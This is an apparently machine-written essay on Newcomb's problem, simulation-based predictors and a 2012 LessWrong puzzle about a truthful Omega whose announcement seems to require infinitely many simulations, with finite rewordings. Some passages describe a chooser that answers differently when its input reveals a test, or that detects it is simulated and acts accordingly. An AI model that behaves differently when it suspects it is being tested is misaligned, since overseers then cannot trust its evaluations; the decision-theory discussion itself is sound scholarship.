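# Perfect predictors that simulate the agent: do they need infinitely many simulations, and do finite versions give the same results?

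## Newcomb's problem and prediction by simulation

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when the outcomes of its acts are uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent, the chooser, faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the second, and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor that is good at forecasting people's decisions put the $1,000,000 in the second box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the chooser to take both. The chooser knows all of this except the prediction. Many later writers call the predictor Omega.

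| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The case for one box and the case for two

The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box then yields 1,000,000r dollars on average, and taking both yields 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r). Taking one box has the higher average when r exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, use an accuracy of 90% in their calculation, which gives averages of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

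The argument for taking both boxes is based on their contents, regardless of the predictor's track record. By the time the chooser deliberates, the million is either in the second box or not, and nothing the chooser does can change that. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Because taking both is better by $1,000 in either case, decision theorists say that it dominates taking only the second box.

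An obvious objection is that anyone who accepts the dominance argument will almost certainly leave with $1,000. Nozick replied, in comments that Gardner printed in the 1974 *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, that people who take both boxes expect this and still think it best to take both. A more technical objection is that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the state of the world is probabilistically independent of the act. Nozick responded with a parallel case. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One carried a fatal hereditary disease together with an inherited bent for scholarship, and the other had neither. The son somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing baseball would be evidence that he did not inherit the disease. Nozick thought it wild to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice has no effect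 on who the father was. An act can be evidence about a state without influencing it, and in Nozick's view only influence should count against using dominance reasoning.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) deny that such cases are parallel. Their example is a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but their reply also applies to the hereditary disease. Neither a lesion nor a gene contains a model of anyone's reasoning. The predictor builds such a model and fills the box according to what the model does, so in a sense the prediction depends on the decision, while the disease does not. Much of the dispute is about whether this kind of dependence, with no causal path from the act to the box, should guide a choice.

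People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 readers who sent *Scientific American* a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both, according to Nozick's count in Gardner. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that no such predictor could exist. Philosophers lean towards taking both boxes, by 39.0% to 31.2% in a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*.

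### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences. Neither act affects the contents of the second box, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* explains this test as the agent imagining, for each possible choice, being told that it had made that choice. News that the agent had taken only the second box would be excellent, because the million would then almost certainly be there, so EDT recommends taking only that box.

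Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) has the chooser decide as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed a successor called functional decision theory, compare the chooser and the predictor's model of the chooser to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which everyone expects to give the same answer to the same sum. A chooser who reasons this way rules out the possibility that it takes both boxes after a competent predictor expected it to take one. It takes one box because it is comparing a full box with an empty box plus $1,000.

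Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) ranks whole policies, which are rules that assign an act to every input the chooser might receive. It evaluates them from a standpoint before any input has arrived. In Newcomb's problem the chooser sees the same thing whatever the second box contains, so a policy amounts to a single act, and UDT recommends taking one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) reaches the same answer by asking what the chooser would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time.

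TDT and UDT therefore recommend one-boxing, as EDT does, but for a different reason. That difference leads to different recommendations in the medical cases, where EDT on its standard reading recommends against smoking and functional decision theory does not.

### Accuracy, truthfulness and simulation

Stories about Omega tend not to separate the predictor's accuracy, its truthfulness, and its method of simulating the chooser. Nozick's problem stipulates only accuracy and gives no figure for it, just that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Others supplied numbers later. Yudkowsky and Soares use 99%, while Yudkowsky's earlier *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* gives Omega a record of 100 correct predictions out of 100.

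A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading. If 990 of 1,000 people take both boxes, a predictor that always expects people to take both is right 99% of the time but has no skill, and the ten people who take one box all find it empty. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, avoids this problem by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take both, which is the kind of accuracy the argument for taking one box relies on.

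Truthfulness concerns what the predictor says, and Nozick's predictor need not say anything. Nozick stipulates that the chooser knows the rules, that the predictor knows this, and so on. On the forum LessWrong, where Omega often appears as the predictor, honesty became one of its fixed traits. Honesty is separate from predictive accuracy, since a predictor could have either without the other. A truthful predictor says nothing false to anyone it addresses, but "anyone" may or may not include simulated choosers. The sentence "there is $1,000 in front of you" is true when the real chooser hears it. When a program inside the predictor's computer receives the same sentence as input, there is no money, and arguably nothing can be in front of the program.

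Nozick suggested that the predictor might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Predicting accurately enough for EDT and CDT to give different answers may not require unusual technology. Neal describes predictors that use only statistical patterns, drawing on facts about a person's history and the results of an examination, and argues that present technology is enough to build them.

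Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy requires a predictor that accurately simulates the participant's thoughts. If he is right, a story in which Omega almost never errs implies that Omega uses simulation, even if the story doesn't specify a method. However, his argument is about human choosers and a predictor within the physical world. If the chooser is a short computer program, the predictor could prove what the program will choose by analyzing its code instead of running it.

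Simulation also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that flips a coin, simulates the chooser on tails, and on heads fills the box or leaves it empty at random. It simulates half the time and is right 75% of the time. They also give a case in which the prediction method makes a difference under CDT. If the predictor read the chooser's DNA at birth, then according to CDT an adult should not even commit in advance to taking one box, because the commitment would come too late to affect the reading.

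### One call to predict, one call to choose

To simulate a chooser is to run its decision process on a given input and see what it outputs. Suppose the chooser is a program that takes a description of its situation, `story`, and returns 1 for one box or 2 for both. Newcomb's problem then fits in three lines:

```
def newcomb(chooser, story):
    second_box = 1000000 if chooser(story) == 1 else 0
    return second_box if chooser(story) == 1 else second_box + 1000
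```

The second line is the predictor, which calls the chooser once and fills the box according to the answer. The third line calls the chooser again for the real choice and pays out. If the chooser always gives the same output for the same input, one simulation is enough for the predictor to be right every time. The chooser then receives $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, and the other two entries in the payoff table, $0 and $1,001,000, never occur.

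This works because the predictor has the chooser's code and the input that the chooser will receive. The Alignment Forum's entry *Perfect Predictor* describes perfect prediction in the same way, barring a machine error or a hacker. Both calls must receive the same `story`. If the text in the first call contained the words "this is only a test", a chooser could give one answer there and another when the money was real, and the prediction would be unreliable. A chooser that flips a coin can also answer differently on the two calls, and then all four entries in the table are possible.

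The three lines adapt a program in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a LessWrong post that uses it to prove that a UDT chooser takes one box. This chooser has the source code of the whole program, including its own, and can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether any given program ever stops. With the oracle, it can find out what a formal system such as Peano arithmetic proves. For each act, it looks for a payoff that provably follows from the act, then performs the act with the highest such payoff. One can prove from the text of the program, without knowing how the chooser decides, that taking one box implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000.

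A spurious proof could mislead the chooser. If the system proved that the chooser does not take one box, it would also prove that taking one box yields $42, or any other sum, because a false premise implies anything. To prevent this, a preliminary rule makes the chooser immediately perform any act that the system proves it will not perform. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove that the chooser will not perform an act. The only payoffs it can prove are the two genuine ones, so the chooser takes one box.

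### What "the same result" can mean

A finite version of a decision problem is a restatement that needs only finitely many simulations, or finitely many with probability one. Giving the same result as the original could mean that each decision theory recommends the same choice, that the theories rank in the same order by how much their followers earn, or that the predictor responds to each policy a chooser might adopt as it would in the original.

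Judging which choice is rational is different from measuring which choice earns more. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers a variant with transparent boxes, where the chooser can see what both contain. Schwarz holds that taking both is rational there, but grants that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one ends up with a million dollars. Sjölander (2026) shows in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that the ranking of theories by earnings can also change while their recommendations stay the same. Sjölander measures a theory by what people would earn on average if someone brought the whole population to follow it. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both boxes" prediction would rise if people followed CDT instead of EDT. Followers of CDT gain the extra $1,000 and lose Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so they come out ahead whenever Δ is below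 0.001.

A predictor that judges people by age and education might predict the current population's choices accurately. Its forecasts would not change if everyone took a course in decision theory, so Δ would be zero and followers of CDT would earn $1,000 more than followers of EDT. The predictor in the three-line program runs the chooser's procedure, so Δ is one and followers of EDT earn $999,000 more. With either predictor, CDT recommends taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough.

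Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor's behaviour with a dependence function F(p), the probability that the predictor fills the second box when the chooser takes one box with probability p. For the three-line program, F(p) = p. For the predictor that flips a coin before deciding whether to simulate, F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty whenever it expects the chooser to randomise, so F(1) = 1 and F(p) = 0 for every smaller p.

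The three-line program and Nozick's predictor give the same results for anyone who always takes one box or always takes both. But someone who decides by tossing a fair coin earns an average of $500,500 with the program and $500 with Nozick's predictor. So a finite version can match Nozick's problem on the two pure choices and still be a different problem.

The average payoff of any policy is 1,000,000F(p) + 1,000(1 − p), so a given policy earns the same average payoff in any two versions with the same dependence function. CDT may still recommend different choices in the two versions, because its advice depends on what the chooser believes its act can cause, and that belief may change if the chooser suspects that it is the simulation.

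The three-line program stops after one simulation because `story` does not have to mention a simulation. Now suppose that a predictor that never lies, even to simulated choosers, announces that it has already simulated the chooser facing this exact problem. Does the announcement require infinitely many simulations to be true? If a finite version can replace it, which of the verdicts, the payoff ranking and the predictor's behaviour stay the same?

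## A truthful predictor that has already simulated this very problem

### Problem 1 and its payoffs

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post by the user drnickbone, presents cases in which timeless decision theory (TDT) seems to earn less than its rivals. In Problem 1, experience has shown that Omega is always truthful. Omega presents the usual two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with either $1,000,000 or nothing. It then announces that before the chooser came in, it simulated "this problem as presented to an agent running TDT". Omega doesn't reveal what the simulated agent chose, but says that it put $1,000,000 in B if that agent took only B and left B empty if the agent took both boxes.

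In Problem 1, Omega simulates a TDT agent whoever is in the room, whereas in Newcomb's problem it predicts the person in the room. This is why a TDT agent earns less than other agents in Problem 1. A TDT chooser treats its own decision and the simulated agent's as a single output, so it takes only B, as it would in Newcomb's problem. Any other chooser can work through that reasoning, conclude that B is full, and safely take both boxes.

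| Theory followed in the room | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | only B | $1,000,000 |
| CDT | both | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | both | $1,001,000 |

EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem but both boxes here, because an EDT agent's choice gives no evidence about what the simulated TDT agent did. The post notes that box A could hold any amount up to $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so the other agents could earn up to twice as much as a TDT agent.

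drnickbone considered the problem as fair as Newcomb's, since the payoff depends only on which boxes the chooser takes. Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that the announcement gives everyone except TDT agents an extra piece of information, namely that they are not in the simulation. A variant from the discussion removes this asymmetry. Omega flips a coin and simulates a CDT agent facing the problem on heads and a TDT agent on tails. Now a CDT chooser might be in a simulation too. If CDT agents take both boxes and TDT agents take one, CDT choosers average $501,000 and TDT choosers $500,000 (the comment gives $500,500 for CDT, which is a slip). TDT still earns $1,000 less, and Omega still reports a simulation of the very problem it is presenting.

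The ranking in the table depends on what the simulated agent heard. If Omega had given it plain Newcomb's problem, with no mention of a simulation, a real TDT agent would know that it faced a different problem, and one commenter argued that it could then take both boxes like everyone else. TDT falls behind only if the real agent cannot tell its situation from the simulated agent's, so the simulated agent has to hear the announcement too.

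### Four premises that cannot all hold

If the simulated agent hears the announcement, and Omega is truthful to simulated agents, then Omega must have run an earlier simulation before that one. The commenters who noticed this gave the conclusion in a sentence or two. Spelled out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Every chooser, real or simulated, hears the announcement.
2. The announcement is true for every chooser who hears it.
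3. Omega finishes each simulation before the choice of the chooser who hears about it.
4. Omega runs only finitely many simulations.

Chooser 0, the person in the room, hears that Omega has simulated a TDT agent in this problem. This is true, so there is a simulated chooser 1, who faces the same problem and therefore hears the same announcement. It is true for chooser 1 as well, so there is a chooser 2, and so on. Chooser 2 chose before chooser 1, who chose before chooser 0, and nobody can choose before themselves, so no chooser appears twice in this sequence. Each step therefore adds a new simulation, and Omega must have run infinitely many, which contradicts the premise that it ran finitely many.

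Conversely, if Omega runs only finitely many simulations, the chooser in the first one to finish hears something false. Suppose that Omega ran exactly seven. The chooser in the first to finish heard that Omega had already simulated this problem, when Omega had not. Running an eighth simulation before the others would make the announcement true for that chooser, but the chooser in the eighth would then hear the same falsehood.

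A comment on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, a LessWrong post from March 2010 or earlier, applies this reasoning to a related problem of Yudkowsky's. If the simulation is deterministic and starts from identical conditions, the simulator must have told the first copy about a previous copy when none existed.

A short program shows the same thing. Here `tdt` is the TDT agent, `announcement` is what Omega says, and the function returns the chooser's decision, 1 for only box B or 2 for both:

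```
def problem_1(chooser):
    earlier = problem_1(tdt)
    box_b = 1000000 if earlier == 1 else 0
    return chooser(announcement)
```

The second line is the simulation that Omega reports. Because it runs the whole problem, it begins with another simulation, which begins with another, and so on. No call reaches its last line, so no agent, real or simulated, hears the announcement. If the second line were `earlier = tdt(announcement)`, the program would stop after one simulation, but the simulated agent would receive a false report, since no simulation came before that one.

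Because "this problem" refers to itself, unpacking the phrase gives an endless description: a problem in which Omega has simulated a problem in which Omega has simulated a problem, and so on. An endless description can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* cites the philosopher Daniel Nolan for the view that a regress of descriptions is no cause for worry in itself, because a single state of the world may make all of them true. Omega's announcement is more troubling because each layer of the description reports a separate event that must already have happened.

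### The exchange in the comments

One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, apparently Davorak, objected that the announcement is a lie in the first simulation, so anyone who hears it has evidence that Omega is sometimes untruthful. drnickbone replied that Omega's reputation for truthfulness comes from real people who have faced its problems, and that nobody outside the simulations has experienced what it says in them. On this reading, the announcement need only be true for the real chooser, so one simulation is enough and the payoffs in the table stand. drnickbone also suggested rewordings under which Omega would not have to lie even to simulated agents.

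Another commenter pointed out a problem with limiting Omega's truthfulness. If Omega can lie to simulated agents, a chooser must know that it is not simulated before it can trust Omega, and a TDT agent in Problem 1 does not know this. The commenter added that a chooser who ignored everything Omega said would take both boxes.

That goes further than the doubt justifies. A TDT chooser only has to doubt the report of an earlier simulation, and only because it might be the simulated agent. If it is, its choice determines what Omega puts in the real box B. If it is not, the report is true, and Omega has already filled box B according to what the same decision procedure chose in the simulation. Taking only B is the better policy in both cases. So a false report to the simulated agent need not change what TDT recommends, provided the chooser still trusts Omega about the rule for filling the box.

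Elsewhere in the thread, one commenter argued that an always truthful Omega did not lie to the simulation either, so it must have run infinitely many simulations before that one. Another replied that Omega can't have done "literally infinitely many simulations", and that if the story required them, defenders of TDT could dismiss it as impossible. The second commenter had not yet considered whether a changed version could give the same result without infinitely many simulations.

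The commenter then added to the same comment, withdrawing the objection because it would also apply to the original Newcomb's problem and so could not be right. The commenter concluded that there had to be a correct way to formalise the case. The reply was that Newcomb's problem does not specify that Omega simulates anyone. For all the chooser knows, Omega uses magic, a time loop, or quantum entanglement between the box and the chooser's mind.

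The answer is correct, but the withdrawal was unnecessary for a simpler reason as well. Even when Omega does predict by simulation in Newcomb's problem, it need not report this to the chooser. The regress in Problem 1 comes from the report, so someone can reject Problem 1 as impossible and still accept Newcomb's problem. (Maitzen and Wilson (2003) do allege a regress in Newcomb's problem itself, but theirs concerns the circumstances in which the chooser decides.)

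Commenters also disagreed about whether Problem 1 was well defined. One thought it needed serious mathematics, because the simulation's result is part of the problem that Omega simulates, and a description in English cannot show that such a circular problem has a solution. The comment compared this to Gödel's work in logic, where self-reference requires an explicit construction. Another commenter saw no difficulty, because Omega never tells the agent in advance what the agent will output, so the simulation and the real choice can both run in finite time. This commenter offered to write the program for Omega and the boxes, given any agent as a program.

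Such a program can be finite, as the altered second line above shows, but the fact that it stops doesn't establish that Omega told the truth to everyone in it. If the program tells the simulated agent that a previous run took place, it tells the agent something false. The offer resolves the worry about whether the payoffs exist, but not the worry about truthfulness.

### Is an endless chain contradictory or only unrealisable?

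One commenter held that a problem in which Omega is truthful to everyone and runs infinitely many simulations should not affect the choice of a decision theory, because nobody could set it up in the physical world. Another distinguished incoherent problems from merely impossible ones, which could exist if magic did. An incoherent problem has no right choice because it describes no situation, but an impossible one may still show what a theory recommends.

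The other three premises are consistent with one another. They all hold if the real choice is at noon today and there was one simulation at noon on every earlier day, without end. Every chooser, real or simulated, is told that Omega has already simulated the problem, and this is true because there was a simulation the day before. In a finite chain, the chooser in the earliest simulation would be told this falsely, but this chain has no earliest simulation.

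The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples that help to judge such a chain. In arithmetic, every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many. Few people object to this, because nobody has a reason to think that there are only finitely many. The principle that every event has an earlier event as its cause also generates an endless series, but this one faces an empirical objection. Past time seems to have begun with the Big Bang a finite time ago, which leaves no room for endlessly many events at regular intervals. Endlessly many events could fit into two minutes if each interval were half as long as the one after it. But the earlier intervals would then become arbitrarily short, and there is some reason to think that no change can take less than a certain minimum time.

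Omega's simulations are events, so the same objections apply to them, and a faster computer would not remove all of those objections. Suppose the simulations fill a two-minute period, each one half as long as the next. At any moment after the period begins, Omega has already finished infinitely many, so there is no first simulation for it to start. Science fiction sometimes imagines a machine that completes endlessly many steps in a finite time by doing each step twice as fast as the last. Even that machine has a first step, whereas Omega would have to finish a series that has a last member but no first.

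An endless chain of simulations is therefore consistent but, as far as anyone knows, impossible to run. Anyone who wants Problem 1 to describe a possible test of decision theories has to keep the number of simulations finite and drop some other assumption. Someone who only wants to find out what TDT recommends can keep the endless chain, provided that it determines what the choosers do.

### What the chain leaves open

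The chain alone does not determine whether the choosers take one box or both. Omega fills each chooser's box B according to the choice made one level deeper. If every chooser takes only B, every box B is full and each chooser gets $1,000,000. If every chooser takes both, every box B is empty and each gets $1,000. In both cases Omega has told the truth and followed its rule at every level.

Stranger patterns are also consistent with Omega's rule, which makes the contents of each chooser's box B depend on the next chooser's choice but doesn't restrict the choices themselves. For example, the choosers could alternate, with chooser 0 taking only B, chooser 1 taking both boxes, chooser 2 taking only B, and so on. Chooser 0 then finds B empty and gets nothing, because chooser 1 took both. Chooser 1 finds B full, because chooser 2 took only B, and gets $1,001,000.

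A time loop would leave the same gap. If Omega could report a simulation that had not yet finished, one simulated chooser would be enough, because Omega's announcement to that chooser could refer to the chooser's own simulation. Box B would be full if the chooser took only that box and empty if the chooser took both, and either outcome would be consistent.

One commenter argued that the regress can be resolved because every TDT agent in the chain faces exactly the same problem. The agents must therefore all make the same decision, so TDT takes one box and Omega knows it. Another commenter added that agents get $1,000 if those at every level take both boxes, and the million if they all take one.

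Identical deterministic procedures with identical input give identical output, which rules out the alternating pattern but leaves "all take one" and "all take both". The argument then relies on TDT itself, under which the agent compares these two and picks the better one. If there were instead a CDT agent at every level, each convinced that its choice cannot affect its own box, they would all take both. Another comment noted that when the announcement is about a simulated CDT agent, everyone takes both and gets $1,000.

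So the chain of simulations doesn't determine the outcome, but the decision theory can, because the boxes are shut. Each chooser's only input is the announcement, which is the same at every level, so the chooser can decide without waiting for a result from deeper in the chain. Omega could therefore also find out what the TDT agents do by reasoning about TDT. The endless simulations would still have to take place for the announcement to be true, but Omega would not need them to decide what to put in the box.

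They also don't change what a TDT agent can expect to earn. Suppose that every agent in the chain independently takes only B with probability p. Each box B is then full with probability p, just as in the three-line program for Newcomb's problem, so the average payoffs are the same and the best policy is again to take only B every time. For a TDT agent in the room, a version with one simulation gives the same verdict as the endless chain, and the same average payoff for every such policy. Choosers who follow other theories earn $1,001,000 in both versions, as long as the simulated TDT agents take only B.

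### Adding up the simulated rewards

Those payoffs count only the real agent's money, but some commenters wanted to count the simulated agent's too. One observed that if TDT cares about accurate simulations of itself, it does better than CDT in Problem 1 even with a single simulation. The simulated and real agents each win $1,000,000, for a total of $2,000,000, while the CDT chooser gets $1,001,000. Even if box A held $999,999, TDT would still be a dollar ahead.

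The first reply was that Omega doesn't have to pay the simulated agent, since the simulation can end as soon as the agent has chosen. But a truthful Omega has told that agent that there is money in the boxes. Another commenter concluded that either Omega also rewards simulated agents, or the real chooser knows something the simulated ones don't. If Omega does pay, it is unclear what payment would consist of. One participant asked whether Omega would have to keep the simulated world running so the agent could spend the million.

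A commenter argued that, with an endless chain, a trustworthy Omega would give the simulated TDT agents infinite utility between them, while the CDT chooser got $1,001,000. Nobody in the exchange mentioned that the total would also be infinite if every agent in the chain took both boxes and got $1,000. An agent that cared only about the total would therefore have no reason to prefer one box to two, so the argument is flawed as a defence of TDT.

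A different way of comparing infinite sums could restore the preference for taking only B. The first n choosers, counting back from the room, receive n × $1,000,000 in total if all take only B and n × $1,000 if all take both, so taking only B gives the larger total for every n. Comparing the two policies chooser by chooser gives the same answer without a sum. Either method adds a rule to the problem, since the infinite sums alone can't distinguish the policies.

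The comparison between TDT and CDT also depends on whose earnings the simulated rewards count as. In Problem 1, Omega simulates TDT agents whether the person in the room follows TDT or CDT. In the version with one simulation where Omega pays everyone, it pays out $2,000,000 in total if the person follows TDT and $2,001,000 if the person follows CDT, because the simulated TDT agent still wins its million. TDT comes out ahead only if the simulated agent's money is counted when the person follows TDT but not when the person follows CDT.

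One participant objected to the whole approach, arguing that paying the simulated agents changes the problem. The original criticism was that TDT earns less when simulated agents receive nothing the real chooser cares about. In that version, there are no simulated winnings to add to the real chooser's total, and the TDT chooser still leaves with $1,000 less than everyone else.

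## Finite rewordings of the truthful predictor

The regress in Problem 1 depends on Omega making the same announcement to every chooser, real or simulated, and telling the truth each time. In the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone and the commenters suggested six rewordings that need only one simulation, or none. Each drops either the requirement that the announcement be true for the simulated agent or the requirement that everyone hear the original announcement.

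TDT's recommendation then depends on what the simulated agent hears. If the person in the room is a TDT agent, they get $1,000,000 if TDT recommends taking only B on hearing the simulated agent's message, plus $1,000 if it recommends taking both boxes on hearing the message in the room. When the messages are identical, the agent cannot collect both sums, so they take only B and get $1,000,000. When the messages differ and the agent knows this, they can respond differently to each and collect $1,001,000.

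| Rewording | Premise dropped | Simulations | Who hears something false | TDT agent in the room | CDT agent in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega lies to the simulated agent | true for everyone | 1 | the simulated agent | only B, $1,000,000 | both, $1,001,000 |
| Omega leaves the simulated boxes unfilled | true for everyone | 1 | the simulated agent | only B, $1,000,000 | both, $1,001,000 |
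| Omega gives the simulated agent plain Newcomb's problem | everyone hears the announcement | 1 | depends on the wording of that problem | both, $1,001,000 | both, $1,001,000 |
| "Either I ran a simulation, or you are one" | everyone hears the announcement | 1 | nobody | only B, $1,000,000 | both, $1,001,000 |
| Third-person description of the game | everyone hears the announcement | 1 | nobody | only B, $1,000,000 | both, $1,001,000 |
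| "As if I had presented this to a TDT agent" | everyone hears the announcement | 0 or 1 | nobody, if Omega runs no simulation | only B, $1,000,000 | both, $1,001,000 |

The last column is the same throughout because Omega never simulates a CDT agent and the simulated TDT agent takes only B in every version.

### False reports to the simulated agent

The simplest repair, drnickbone's, is to let Omega lie to the simulated agent and require honesty only in the room.

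A commenter who was worried about computation suggested leaving the simulated boxes unfilled. Omega would need the result of a further simulation to fill the simulated agent's box B by the announced rule. But the simulated agent never collects its winnings, so both of its boxes can be empty, as long as the agent can't distinguish the simulated problem from the real one.

Omega can then fill the real box B after one simulation. But it still tells the simulated agent that it ran an earlier simulation and filled the boxes accordingly, and it did neither. So this repair, like having Omega lie, gives up the premise that Omega is truthful, unless Omega also changes what it says.

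The simulated agent must also be unable to notice that its boxes are empty. Another commenter reasoned that a simulated TDT agent that knew it would get no reward would take only B, so that the real TDT agent could take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. A CDT agent in the same position would be indifferent.

Any other clue that the agent is in a simulation would have the same effect as a different message. One participant proposed an agent that takes only B if it detects that it is in a simulation and otherwise takes both. To detect this, it could compare the stars with historical records or check how often cosmic rays flip bits in its memory. drnickbone replied that Omega has the computing power to simulate more or less any surroundings, and that these problems usually take place in a sealed room, where the agent can't see the stars.

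### A different problem in the simulation

Omega could present plain Newcomb's problem to the simulated TDT agent and then tell the person in the room that it has done so. The commenter who proposed this reading argued that a TDT agent in the room should take both boxes, because its problem differs from the simulated agent's. The simulated agent took only B, so the real box B is full. Because the real agent heard a different message, its choice doesn't imply otherwise.

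Another commenter asked why the same reasoning wouldn't justify taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It doesn't because the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts how TDT will respond to the situation TDT is actually in. If TDT takes both boxes, the predictor will have expected it to. In the reworded game, Omega simulates only how TDT responds to Newcomb's problem, which is a different problem from the one TDT now faces. TDT can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and two in the reworded game without contradiction.

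A real TDT agent should take both boxes only if it is nearly sure that the simulated agent heard a different message. If the probability that they heard the same message is c, taking only B has an expected gain of c × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so the agent should take only B whenever c is above 0.001. If Omega said only that it "simulated a TDT agent", without saying what that agent heard, c would probably be above 0.001.

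This rewording eliminates TDT's $1,000 shortfall by changing the problem, since Omega no longer reports a simulation of the situation the real agent is in. The commenter who proposed it later accepted that a TDT agent should take only B if the simulated agent hears exactly what the real one hears.

### Words that are true for everyone

A third way is to use one message that is true both in the room and in the simulation. One commenter suggested Omega could say that either it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem, or the listener is that simulation and the real agent will face the problem afterwards. The first half is true for the person in the room and the second for the simulated agent, so no earlier simulation is necessary. Because both hear the same words, a TDT agent still takes only B.

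In Problem 1, Omega simulates a TDT agent even when the person in the room follows CDT. In that case, if Omega promises the simulated agent that "the real you" will face the problem afterwards, the promise is false, because no real TDT agent will face it. drnickbone's version avoids this. Omega first says that the listener may be one of its simulations, then says that the original announcement holds only if the listener isn't.

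Commenters on *Omega lies*, a LessWrong post about Newcomb's problem, objected to a similar either-or message. One thought that a chooser who heard it would have to assume at least a 50% chance of being a simulation that Omega would switch off after getting its answer. Such a chooser might care more about withholding the answer than about the million. Another said that the message left the problem unchanged only for choosers who care only about real outcomes. Both are right that the message can affect what a chooser wants. But the payoffs in Problem 1 are money paid to the person in the room, and an agent that cares only about those payoffs has no reason to withhold its answer.

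The third-person description does the same job without addressing anyone in particular. A commenter proposed that Omega tell all the agents that they are taking part in a game with simulated agents, that they may be simulated themselves, and what role each agent plays. Such a description might read:

> This game has two players. S is a TDT agent in a simulation, and R is a person in a room. Omega reads this description to S. If S takes only box B, Omega puts $1,000,000 in R's box B, and otherwise it leaves that box empty. Omega puts $1,000 in R's box A. Omega then reads this description to R, who keeps the contents of the boxes R takes.

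These sentences contain neither "you" nor "already", so their truth doesn't depend on who hears them or when. They also make clear that Omega pays only R. A TDT agent that hears the description cannot tell whether it is S or R, and takes only B, whereas a CDT agent knows that it is R.

drnickbone's final suggestion in *Problematic Problems for TDT* was for Omega to say that the boxes hold just what they would hold if a TDT agent had faced this problem. This reports no past event at all. It is a claim about what TDT would do, and if Omega can work that out by reasoning, it needs no simulation. If it does run one, the simulated agent hears about boxes that Omega has not yet filled, and Omega needs an either-or wording again to stay honest with it.

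Davorak doubted that Omega could truthfully say even this, because the problem might amount to a self-referential equation with no solution. If s is Omega's sentence and TDT(s) is the answer a TDT agent gives on hearing it, then s is true if box B is full when TDT(s) is "only B" and empty when TDT(s) is "both". The answer doesn't appear in s, so there is no equation to solve. Omega only has to find out what TDT(s) is, then fill box B or leave it empty to match.

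TDT might never reach an answer. drnickbone thought that Omega could get one by simulating TDT, but another commenter replied that nobody had shown that TDT settles questions about TDT. A third pointed to formal versions of UDT, with proofs that the programs stop and return the right answer. Davorak's worry is unfounded for those programs. For TDT as people described it informally in 2012, they still had to assume that the agent would finish deliberating.

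### Can Omega lie to a simulation?

If false statements to simulated agents don't count as lies, the first two repairs are as good as the others. *Omega lies* argues that they do count, and that such statements occur well beyond Problem 1. For example, when Omega predicts by simulation in Newcomb's problem, the simulated chooser hears that Omega has already decided, which isn't true yet.

The post's second example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a coin and asks the chooser for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega rewards the chooser only if the chooser would have paid on tails. So if Omega predicts by simulation, whenever the real coin lands heads it has to tell a simulated chooser that the coin landed tails. A predictor that uses some other method tells nobody anything false, but according to the post it still has to estimate how the chooser would react to a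 falsehood that the chooser would believe because it came from Omega.

One commenter replied that Omega isn't lying about the coin, because it is referring to the simulated coin, which did land tails in the simulated world. The commenter asked why anyone would treat the simulated chooser as a person who can be deceived, but not treat the simulated world as the world the chooser's beliefs are about.

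This is a reasonable defence of counterfactual mugging, but it doesn't carry over to Problem 1. Omega only has to store one value to make a simulated coin land tails. But for it to be true in the simulated world that Omega has already simulated a TDT agent, something in that world must have run the agent, and Omega would have to compute that run as well. If Omega only gave the simulated world a record of a run, the record would be false there too.

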